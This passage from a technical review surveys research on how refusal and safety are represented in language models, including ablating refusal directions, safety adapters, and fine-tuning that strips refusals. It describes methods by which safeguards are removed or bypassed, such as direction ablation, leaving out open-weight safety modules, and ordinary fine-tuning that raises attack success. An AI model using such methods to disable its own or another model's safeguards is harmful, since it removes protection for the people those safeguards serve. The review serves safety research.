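| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
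| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

In all five models, the top half strengthened both kinds of learning more than a random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect, whatever the model is learning.

In Llama-2 7B, the top half's advantage over the random half was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics. The top half preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% for the random half, and 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50%. Qwen2.5 3B showed a similar imbalance, while in Llama-3.2 1B the two advantages were nearly equal. These percentages are rough because the gains in mathematics are small and rounded to two decimals. The top alignment directions may well be somewhat more related to safety than to arithmetic, but the difference is much too small for a filter meant to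 remove one and spare the other.

Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the test on the two Llama models, using the weight changes from training the base model only on safe responses. The results were similar, but this training had not made the models very safe. It lowered the harmfulness of Llama-2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own training lowered it to 1.74. Directions from such a weakly trained model are poor evidence about where safety is located in a well-trained one.

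### Filtering harmful learning out of a mixture

A company is more likely to face a dataset that is partly harmful than one that is wholly harmful, so Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 20% harmful answers and 80% mathematics. They then removed the top alignment directions from the update. The more they removed, the more both harmfulness and accuracy fell. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness by about as much but lowered accuracy less.

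Their printed figures are for the opposite operation, which keeps only the chosen directions, and they also show no advantage for the alignment directions. In Llama-2 7B, the full update raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. Keeping the top half of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.25 and a harmfulness of 2.15, while keeping a random half gave 0.26 and 2.09.

Utility in these experiments means newly learned arithmetic. General knowledge hardly changed, with MMLU accuracy staying at 61% to 62% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 64% to 65% in the 3B model, however much of the update the researchers kept. The models also still refused only about 3% to 6% of harmless questions that sound alarming. Training on the mixture therefore made these models somewhat more harmful without making them less knowledgeable, and in that practical sense their safety was separable. But Ponkshe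 and colleagues could not find a way to separate harmful learning from useful learning that had happened in the same training run.

### Overlap between the changes

The top directions of the alignment difference might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also compared the main directions of different updates with each other. For two updates, they took as many top directions as they needed to cover a chosen share of each one's energy, and arranged them as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. Mode subspace overlap is then

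MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when the smaller lies wholly inside the larger. Random subspaces overlap a little too, by max(k₁, k₂)/d on average in a space of d dimensions. With 100 and 200 directions out of 4,096, that baseline is about 0.05.

If there were a safety subspace, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both have acted on it, in opposite ways, and the overlap between their updates should have been unusually large. It was above the random baseline, but so was every other overlap, and it was not the largest in any layer of any model. The harmful update was usually closer to the mathematics update than to the alignment update. With the models trained only on safe responses, the largest overlap was between the safety and mathematics updates.

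Part of this may come from how the updates were made. The harmful and mathematics runs could resemble each other because they started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas the alignment difference came from much longer training with many aims. This explains less about the models trained on safe responses, because that training also used the same settings. The pattern also held for a copy of Llama-3.2 1B that the researchers had aligned with DPO. Filtering ten layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B one at a time did not separate safety from learning in any of them.

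*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different refusal examples push a fine-tuned model's weights in nearly the same few directions, so that one general example gives almost the same update as a whole batch. This is compatible with the results above, because training on other tasks, such as mathematics, could use those directions too.

Undoing refusals is less constrained. *Safety Anchor* (2026) confined harmful fine-tuning to a single randomly chosen direction in each trained weight matrix, and the fine-tuning still got past the safeguards. Random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular to each other, so there must be a great many independent ways to weaken refusal, and a defence that blocks a few of them leaves the rest open.

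### Overlap in activations

Ponkshe and colleagues also applied the overlap measure to each model's activations on 5,000 competition mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful or toxic prompts. They compared the main directions in layers 65% to 90% of the way through the network. All the sets overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the mathematics problems. They take this as evidence that a model has no distinct region for unsafe inputs.

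The overlap measure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because two kinds of prompt can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to separate with a linear classifier. In a model whose activations consist of two numbers, for example, harmful prompts might produce (5, 1) and (−5, 1), and harmless ones (5, −1) and (−5, −1). Both sets vary mostly along the first number and span the whole plane, so their overlap is a perfect 1, but the sign of the second number always distinguishes them. The probes of Cao and colleagues did separate harmful from harmless prompts in real models.

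### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that, in the chat models tested, removing one direction from the activations stopped most refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Later work has kept this central observation but revised most of the rest of the account, including the number of directions.

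Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of comparing average activations. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction could control refusal to some degree. A cone contains every combination of its basis directions with no negative coefficients. The weakest directions had much less effect on refusal in cones with more dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations also have more dimensions.

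Removing a refusal direction had previously seemed to do little harm to other abilities, except on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The same study found that optimizing the direction makes the drop in TruthfulQA scores smaller. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with a direction found by the older method, but only to 56.7 with an optimized one. Across all the models tested, the optimized direction avoided about 40% of the drop. Some of the apparent link between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from a crude estimate of the direction, but some remained with the better estimate.

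Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including some unrelated to danger. The kinds include declining to help with crime, asking for missing information and explaining that a model has no body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

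Despite these angles, adding almost any of the directions had the same effect. At the strengths Joad and colleagues report, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The refusals differed mainly in wording, with one direction producing reminders that the model isn't human and another producing moral objections. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. They found a core set of features shared by the different kinds of refusal, plus many others specific to a style or subject.

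Their results for removing directions are harder to interpret. According to the text, safety refusals collapsed when the general safety direction was removed. On a pool of prompts of all kinds, removing the same direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 70% to 87% into answers. The gap between the mixture and the individual directions supports the idea of a common core, but the low figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile with the reported collapse.

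Why refusal should be so concentrated is a separate puzzle, and Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that the wording of the training data is partly responsible. Refusals tend to begin alike, often with "I'm sorry". For a training example whose refusal begins with token r, the gradient at the last layer is

g = −w_r + Wp,

where w_r is the model's output vector for that token, W holds the output vectors of all tokens and p holds the predicted probabilities. Training moves against the gradient, toward w_r. If every refusal starts with the same token, every example pushes the same way.

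Labunets measures concentration by stable rank, the total energy of a matrix divided by the energy of its top direction. The matrix M above has a stable rank of 26/25, or 1.04. For the table of first tokens in a set of refusals, stable rank equals one divided by the frequency of the most common token, so it is 1.25 if 80% of the refusals begin with "I" and 16 if there are 16 equally common openings. In OLMo-2 1B, a small model with openly released training stages, the refusal activations for 60 harmful prompts had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

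To test the explanation, Labunets taught copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. More varied openings gave the activations a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction then suppressed fewer refusals. Labunets tested only one model, with a billion parameters, and did not try removing several directions at once. Varied openings probably make refusal somewhat harder to suppress, but Labunets doubts they would be a complete defence.

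### Recognizing harm and refusing

A refusal direction might represent the judgment that a request is harmful, or only the tendency to decline. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models have a direction for each. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful. Activations at the end of the full prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, clustered by whether the model was going to refuse, so harmful requests it was about to accept were grouped with harmless requests it accepted.

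To check that the directions have different effects, the researchers gave the model harmless instructions, then asked whether each instruction could cause harm, with "No" or "Certainly" as the possible answers. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The researchers infer that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment, but a refusal direction would also encourage words like "No". When a reader raised a related doubt under a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work mainly by eliciting refusal words. The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the model's judgment stayed the same.

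Other evidence for the distinction is stronger. The researchers found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of harmfulness, consistent with what Cao and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on harmless data. They also found that harmfulness directions vary with the type of risk, while refusal directions are more uniform. The 11 distinct directions that Joad and colleagues found may not contradict this, because they were differences between sets of prompts on different subjects and so probably contain some of the subject matter as well as the refusal.

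### Reasoning and the safety direction

If safety and other abilities use overlapping directions, training one could disturb the other even when the data are harmless. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for reasoning training in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and code. The share of harmful HEx-PHI requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model.

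In each original model, they computed a safety direction S from the difference between refusing and complying responses, and a reasoning direction R from the difference between correct and incorrect solutions. They compared the two with a whitened cosine,

cos_w(R, S) = RᵀΣ⁻¹S / √[(RᵀΣ⁻¹R)(SᵀΣ⁻¹S)],

where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and dividing by the covariance keeps that from creating a false resemblance. A negative value means that moving toward better reasoning also means moving away from refusal.

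The value was negative from layer 10 of 36 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 of 28 in the 7B model. The relationship was weak in the layers where fine-tuning had most specifically changed the handling of harmful prompts, with an average size of about 0.13. It was much stronger in the last three layers of the 7B model, where the value averaged −0.71.

The geometric explanation fits the 7B model better than the 3B model. After fine-tuning, activations moved away from the safety direction in all of the 7B model's key layers. In the 3B model, they moved away in some layers and toward it in others, and the average shift was almost zero. Reasoning scores changed little in either model, so the measurement links safety to a direction associated with correct answers more than to a large gain in ability.

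Both models still represented harmfulness after fine-tuning, since a probe for harmful requests remained 98% accurate. A probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The models still refused some requests, as the 3B model failed to fulfil about 80% of the harmful requests and the 7B model about 75%.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage by penalizing movement along S in the training loss. Harmfulness ended at 10.0% in the 3B model and 11.3% in the 7B model, about where it had started. Compared with unpenalized training, accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 2.7 points lower in the 3B model and 4.4 points lower in the 7B model. These differences could be noise, since they come from a single run on 448 questions. This intervention is stronger evidence than the cosine that the direction matters.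 In the 3B model, penalizing seven layers failed because the shift persisted in later layers, and the researchers had to extend the penalty to 14.

The harmfulness rate fell in Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B after similar training on reasoning data. Zhu and colleagues report the cosine only for the two models that became less safe. Measuring it in the other three would show whether it predicts the loss of safety or is present in all five models.

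### How one direction can depend on the whole model

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers, which later layers read. If r is the refusal direction and h is the list near the end of the network, the strength of the refusal signal is approximately

r · h = r · h₀ + r · a₁ + r · a₂ + … ,

where h₀ represents the input and a₁, a₂ and so on are what the layers add. The result is a single number, so blocking it can stop refusals while leaving most of the other information in place. But every term depends on the weights of its own layer and of the layers before it, and those weights also help the model understand requests and solve problems.

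This is how a single refusal direction can be compatible with the results of Ponkshe and colleagues. Many different weight changes can lower the same sum, which is also why *Safety Anchor* could find so many routes past the safeguards. None of the weights involved need be used only for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues see no conflict either. In their view, a direction that controls refusal in one fixed model is a place where a small change has a large effect, which doesn't imply that there is a stable subspace that encodes only safety and survives further training.

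### What linear methods miss

All these measurements detect only straight lines and flat subspaces, so they can miss other structure in what a model computes. Suppose a model refuses when two features have the same sign, as at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and answers when the signs differ, as at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average activation is (0, 0) in both cases, so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction, even though a simple rule separates the cases exactly. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only linear subspaces, so safety could be distinct in a way their measures would not detect.

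Directions that look independent can also affect each other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the usual one, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. When they searched for directions that did not affect each other in any layer, they still found several that affected refusal, each less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these together suppressed more refusals than removing any one alone, which suggests that they belong to partly separate mechanisms. A method that stops at the first effective direction would miss the others and any features that become active only after the usual ones are suppressed.

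SVD can also miss directions that matter for refusal, because it ranks directions by how far training moved the weights. Most of that movement may come from other things alignment training teaches. A small weight change with a large effect on refusal could then rank too low to be included in a test of the top directions. Curvature measures might rank it near the top, because they rank directions by how strongly they affect the model's output.

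## Models built with safety in separate parameters

Ponkshe and colleagues found no way to separate safety from other learning in the weight changes of conventionally trained models. But developers can design a model to have this separation, either by adding a safety module to a model whose own weights stay fixed, or by confining hazardous knowledge to certain parameters and deleting those parameters before release.

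### A safety module beside a fixed model

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, took a model that already followed instructions and never changed its weights. While this main model processes a request, a much smaller network runs beside it and reads the activations of its layers. Each network then gives a score to every possible next token. The system blends the two sets of scores and converts the result into probabilities:

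P = softmax[(1 − w) · z_main + w · z_safety],

where w is the weight of the safety module. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

Suppose there are only two options, complying and refusing. The main model scores them 2 and 0, and the safety module scores them 0 and 4. At w = 0 the blended scores are 2 and 0, so the chance of refusal is e⁰/(e² + e⁰), or 12%. At w = 0.5 the scores are 1 and 2, and the chance is 73%. At w = 1 the scores are 0 and 4, and the chance is 98%. Whoever runs the system can change w at any time without retraining.

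The main test used Zephyr-7B, which had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Krishna and colleagues trained the modules with DPO on human preferences between answers. One module was a compact network that added less than 1% to the computation. Another was a fine-tuned copy of the main model's last two layers, which added about 6%. They also trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same data for comparison.

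Putting safety in separate parameters had little benefit when the modules were always on. The copied layers lowered the StrongREJECT harm score by 86% and kept 92% of Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The LoRA adapter lowered the harm score by 93% and kept 90% of the MT-Bench score. At its best setting, the compact module lowered the harm score by only 45% and kept 91% of the MT-Bench score.

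The results improved when the researchers added a classifier that also reads the main model's activations. The system then used the safety module only for requests the classifier labeled unsafe and left the rest to the main model. The last column of the table shows the percentage of harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection, that the model handled safely.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench (of 10) | MMLU (%) | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (%) |
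|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 |
| LoRA adapter, always on | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Copied layers, unsafe requests only | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 |
| Compact module, unsafe requests only | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 |

The compact module's safety scores may make it look somewhat safer than it is. It writes poorly at full strength, and StrongREJECT gives unhelpful answers a low harm score, so some of the improvement could come from bad answers rather than refusals.

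The safety parameters are separate in this design, but the module still depends on the results of the main model's computation. To measure how much this helps, the researchers compared side modules with independent classifiers of similar size. They used AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe example above a random safe one. With Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, the best side module had an AUC of 0.88 for spotting invented content in summaries, compared with 0.61 for the independent classifier. For unsafe requests, the AUCs were 0.93 and 0.90. Using the main model's computation therefore helped a great deal with spotting invented content, the harder task, but only slightly with recognizing unsafe requests.

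### Adapters trained only on safety data

A simpler design is a LoRA adapter trained only on harmful requests and safe responses. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, 2025) trained such adapters on 4,000 examples for three chat models. They compared the adapters with fine-tuning all the weights, either on the same examples or on those examples mixed with 12,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak, a collection of requests with disguised purposes, and accuracy on MMLU and on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

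| Model | Training | ASR (%) | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | All weights, safety data | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | All weights, mixture | 16.25 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.80 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | All weights, safety data | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | All weights, mixture | 15.30 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
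| | LoRA, safety data | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| | All weights, safety data | 0.00 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| | All weights, mixture | 29.35 | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.15 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

The adapters made all three models much safer and only slightly less useful, except that Mistral lost 3.4 points on MMLU. Fine-tuning all the weights on safety data made the models slightly safer still but much less useful. The two lowest MMLU scores are far below the 25% that guessing would give, so those models can't have been answering normally. Mou and colleagues found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be due to the models refusing all kinds of questions.

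The adapters are also easy to update. The researchers divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one more group in each of three rounds. Llama's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while its MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point.

Mou and colleagues attribute the small cost to geometry. They applied SVD to each original weight matrix W₀ and to the change ΔW that safety training made, and took the top eight input directions of each. The columns of V₀ and V_Δ are these directions, and the entries of

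V_Δᵀ V₀

are the cosines between them. The largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for the adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one the model uses for its other abilities.

The measurement doesn't fully support this conclusion. In 4,096 dimensions, random directions would give a largest cosine of about 0.06 across a whole model, so values just under 0.1 are not far from chance. The top eight directions are also a small part of what a matrix does. A full-rank 4096 × 4096 matrix has 4,096 input directions, which together span the whole space, so no update could be perpendicular to all of them. The measurement does show that full fine-tuning changed how the model handles its strongest input directions and that the adapters mostly didn't.

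Two other results in the paper support the claim better. Compared with full fine-tuning, the adapters changed the model's activations less on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks, even though they changed the weights more in most layers. Adapters trained on finance or programming examples reduced Llama's general performance more than the safety adapter did. Safety may thus be easier to add separately than some other skills.

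### Adapters that switch on for particular requests

An adapter that is always on affects harmless requests too. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a way to set its strength for each request. A small network called a gate reads the activations from three layers and produces a number g between 0 and 1. Each adapted layer then computes

h′ = (W + gΔW)h,

where h is the layer's input and ΔW is the adapter. The gate runs once, before the model starts to answer, and g stays the same for the whole reply. The researchers trained the gate on about 260,000 harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, and the adapter on the harmful ones with safe responses. An extra term in the loss penalized the gate whenever a harmful prompt didn't score well above a harmless one.

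The next table gives each model's ASR on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest questions it refused.

| Model | Version | ASR (%) | Harmless questions refused (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 32.3 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| | All weights fine-tuned | 2.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| | LoRA, always on | 0.0 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
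| | LoRA with gate | 0.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 9.5 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| | All weights fine-tuned | 0.0 | 5.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
| | LoRA, always on | 1.0 | 4.4 | 38.2 | 54.5 |
| | LoRA with gate | 0.0 | 9.6 | 41.6 | 55.4 |

The gate preserved most of Llama's arithmetic ability but recovered none of its lost MMLU accuracy, which ended slightly lower than with the adapter always on. Gemma refused twice as many harmless questions as before. In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the gated adapter lowered the ASR to 2% or less with almost no loss of utility. The gate was better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones in larger models, with its AUC rising from 0.78 to 0.96. This matters because the adapter has little effect on a harmful request with a low gate score.

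Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), from IBM and the University of California, Santa Cruz, divided the safety behaviour further. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, they trained a separate adapter for each of six kinds of harm, such as violence, social bias and profanity. The main model writes a response, a router (also an adapter) classifies it, and the matching adapter rewrites it if it is harmful. These adapters act only on text after a trigger phrase, so the system can reuse the main model's computations instead of processing the conversation again.

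Campbell and colleagues built the system on two Granite 3.3 models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The router worked well, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) above 80% on three datasets. The rewriting adapters added little. On one dataset, a judge model rated the 2B system's rewritten response better than the harmful original in 76% to 99% of cases, depending on the kind of harm, compared with 93% to 100% for the same Granite model without the adapters. The experiments tested routing, rewriting and speed but not general ability. Responses that the router classifies as harmless pass through unchanged, so the loss of utility should depend mainly on false alarms.

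### Who controls the module

When safety is built into separate parameters, a company that runs the model on its own servers can replace a faulty classifier or add an adapter for a new kind of harm without retraining the main model. Auditors can also run the same model with and without the module and attribute any difference to it. They can do this with a conventionally trained model only if the developer kept the version from before safety training.

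Anyone running an open-weight model of this kind can also leave the module out, which requires no training and doesn't reduce utility. This leaves them with the original model. The original Zephyr handles only 15% of JailbreakBench requests safely and ties with one other version for the highest MT-Bench score in the table. Llama-3-8B-Instruct would still refuse many harmful requests without the gated adapter, because it had conventional safety training before it received the adapter.

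A developer could merge an always-on adapter into the weights before release, but could then no longer switch or replace it. Merging would also offer little protection if the original model were public. A gated adapter can't be merged into fixed weights because its strength changes with every request.

*CLEAR* did test one mild kind of tampering, small changes to Gemma's activations. The attack succeeded on 0% to 18% of harmful requests with the gated adapter, depending on the layer, and on 31% to 54% with the always-on one. However, the gated model had an extra defence that pulled its activations back toward those for harmless prompts. The attacker left both the gate and this defence in place, which someone with full control of the model would have no reason to do.

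### Whether ordinary safety training is separable too

These designs show that a few added parameters are enough to produce refusals. For Llama-3-8B, the gate and adapter together have 5.5 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the model. Because the original weights stay fixed, the new behaviour has to be learned in the added parameters. Ordinary safety training can change the original weights, so it may not use a similarly small part of the network.

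The most relevant evidence comes from Mou and colleagues, who trained the same models on the same 4,000 safety examples using different methods. Other abilities suffered little damage with adapters but severe damage when training could change all the weights. The training method therefore seems to affect how separable safety is, and one can't infer the structure of a conventionally trained model from a model with an adapter.

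A safety adapter can weaken a model's other abilities even though its parameters are separate. In the *CLEAR* experiments, an always-on adapter lowered Llama's GSM8K score by more than eight points, and another lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by five. The adapters of Mou and colleagues did less damage, perhaps because they were trained on far fewer examples. The gated designs mostly avoid the problem by sorting requests and not applying the adapter to harmless ones, so they don't need safety and other abilities to occupy different directions in the weights.

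The near-perpendicular adapters don't contradict the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Mou and colleagues compared safety updates with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared them with updates from other training, such as mathematics. An update could avoid the strongest directions of the original model and still overlap with updates from later training.

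### Confining hazardous knowledge and deleting it

Putting safeguards in separate parameters is a weakness because someone who downloads the model can leave them out. If the separate parameters hold dangerous capabilities instead, the developer can delete them before release, and the downloaded model has no safety module to remove.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a training method that blocks some weight updates, depending on the example, so that chosen data changes only a chosen region of the network.

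Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserved a few attention heads and MLP units for the knowledge to be removed, then handled three kinds of text differently during pretraining:

- Text labeled as belonging to the unwanted subject passes through the whole model but changes only the reserved parameters.
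- Text labeled as belonging to other subjects passes through the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabeled text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero for good.

The third category matters because no classifier finds every hazardous document. Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missed documents by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleting the parameters reserved for Spanish. In one run with a 64-million-parameter model, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Once the reserved parameters had begun to specialize in Spanish,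 unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed those parameters too. Leakage into the remaining parameters decreased as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it on equal amounts of biology and other text, and counted the steps it took to predict biology as well as a model that had learned it normally. They repeated this with models that had never seen the biology articles and with one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's activations on unwanted text.

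| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Recovery after gradient masking took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training contained, compared with a tenth after RMU. The gradient-masked model does seem to have lost the knowledge, and restoring it meant teaching most of it again.

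Shilov and colleagues estimate that ordinary training could have matched the masked model's general knowledge with about 5% less computation, and its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment with 38% less. The models were far too small to test for dangerous abilities, so the evidence is limited to how well they predict text. The researchers also expect the method to be weak against users who supply the missing information in the prompt.

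### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Gradient masking requires training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to get a similar result with already pretrained models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. They added eight new experts per layer, copied from the ones that the router favoured most for hazardous text compared with general text. They trained only the new experts on hazardous text, trained the old ones on general text with the new ones switched off, and then deleted the new ones. Finally, they applied RMU to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

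WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, measured hazardous knowledge of biology. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the deletion alone lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 62.9%, and the cleanup lowered it further to 32.4%. MMLU accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly on questions about biology and health. Putting the deleted experts back raised the WMDP-Bio score to 80.8%, so a developer could keep a full version for approved users.

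The paper's main result is that hazardous knowledge hardly returned during further training. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen's score was 42.8%, while a model treated only with RMU went from 44.1% to 78.3%. But Jin and colleagues got the 42.8% by putting the new experts back, fine-tuning the complete model and deleting those experts again. Only the developer can do that. Anyone who downloads the public version has to fine-tune it without the experts, which the researchers also tested.

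| WMDP-Bio accuracy (%) | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| After deletion | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| After deletion and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the experts, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Cleanup without deletion, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Without the experts, fine-tuning restored about half to two-thirds of the lost accuracy, even though the researchers had removed life-science material from the training data. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the score returned almost exactly to its level after deletion alone, so fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the effect of the deletion. Less knowledge returned in Gemma 4 and in a parallel cybersecurity experiment, where scores after fine-tuning were still 7 to 12 points below the level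 after deletion alone.

Deletion therefore had a lasting effect in these experiments, but it removed well under half of the original models' margin over random guessing. The fine-tuning was also ordinary instruction training, so the scores are weak evidence of how quickly someone could deliberately restore the knowledge.

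## Experiments in which refusal is lost and regained through further training

Companies often adapt a model to their own work by fine-tuning it on documents, code or customer questions. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass through the Alpaca instruction dataset, then had GPT-4 rate the models' answers to 330 harmful requests. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another instruction dataset, weakened refusals slightly less. In both models, refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the rest.

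The Llama-2 figures came from Meta's recommended training settings. Larger update steps and smaller batches generally led to a greater loss of refusals, which may be why Wei and colleagues saw Llama-2 lose far more of its refusals after training on Alpaca than Li and Kim did.

### Refusals lost after 100 ordinary examples

Guo and colleagues studied the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also trained each model on 256 or 10,000 additional refusals to make safer versions, which reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI to zero. They then fine-tuned every version on Alpaca, either changing all the weights or using a LoRA adapter. The table shows the average of two runs.

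| Model | Weights trained | ASR (%): before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU (%): before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Instruct | All | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| | LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Llama, 256 added refusals | All | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 30.6 |
| | LoRA | 0 | 24.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
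| Llama, 10,000 added refusals | All | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| | LoRA | 0 | 11.0 | 31.2 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen, Instruct | All | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| | LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

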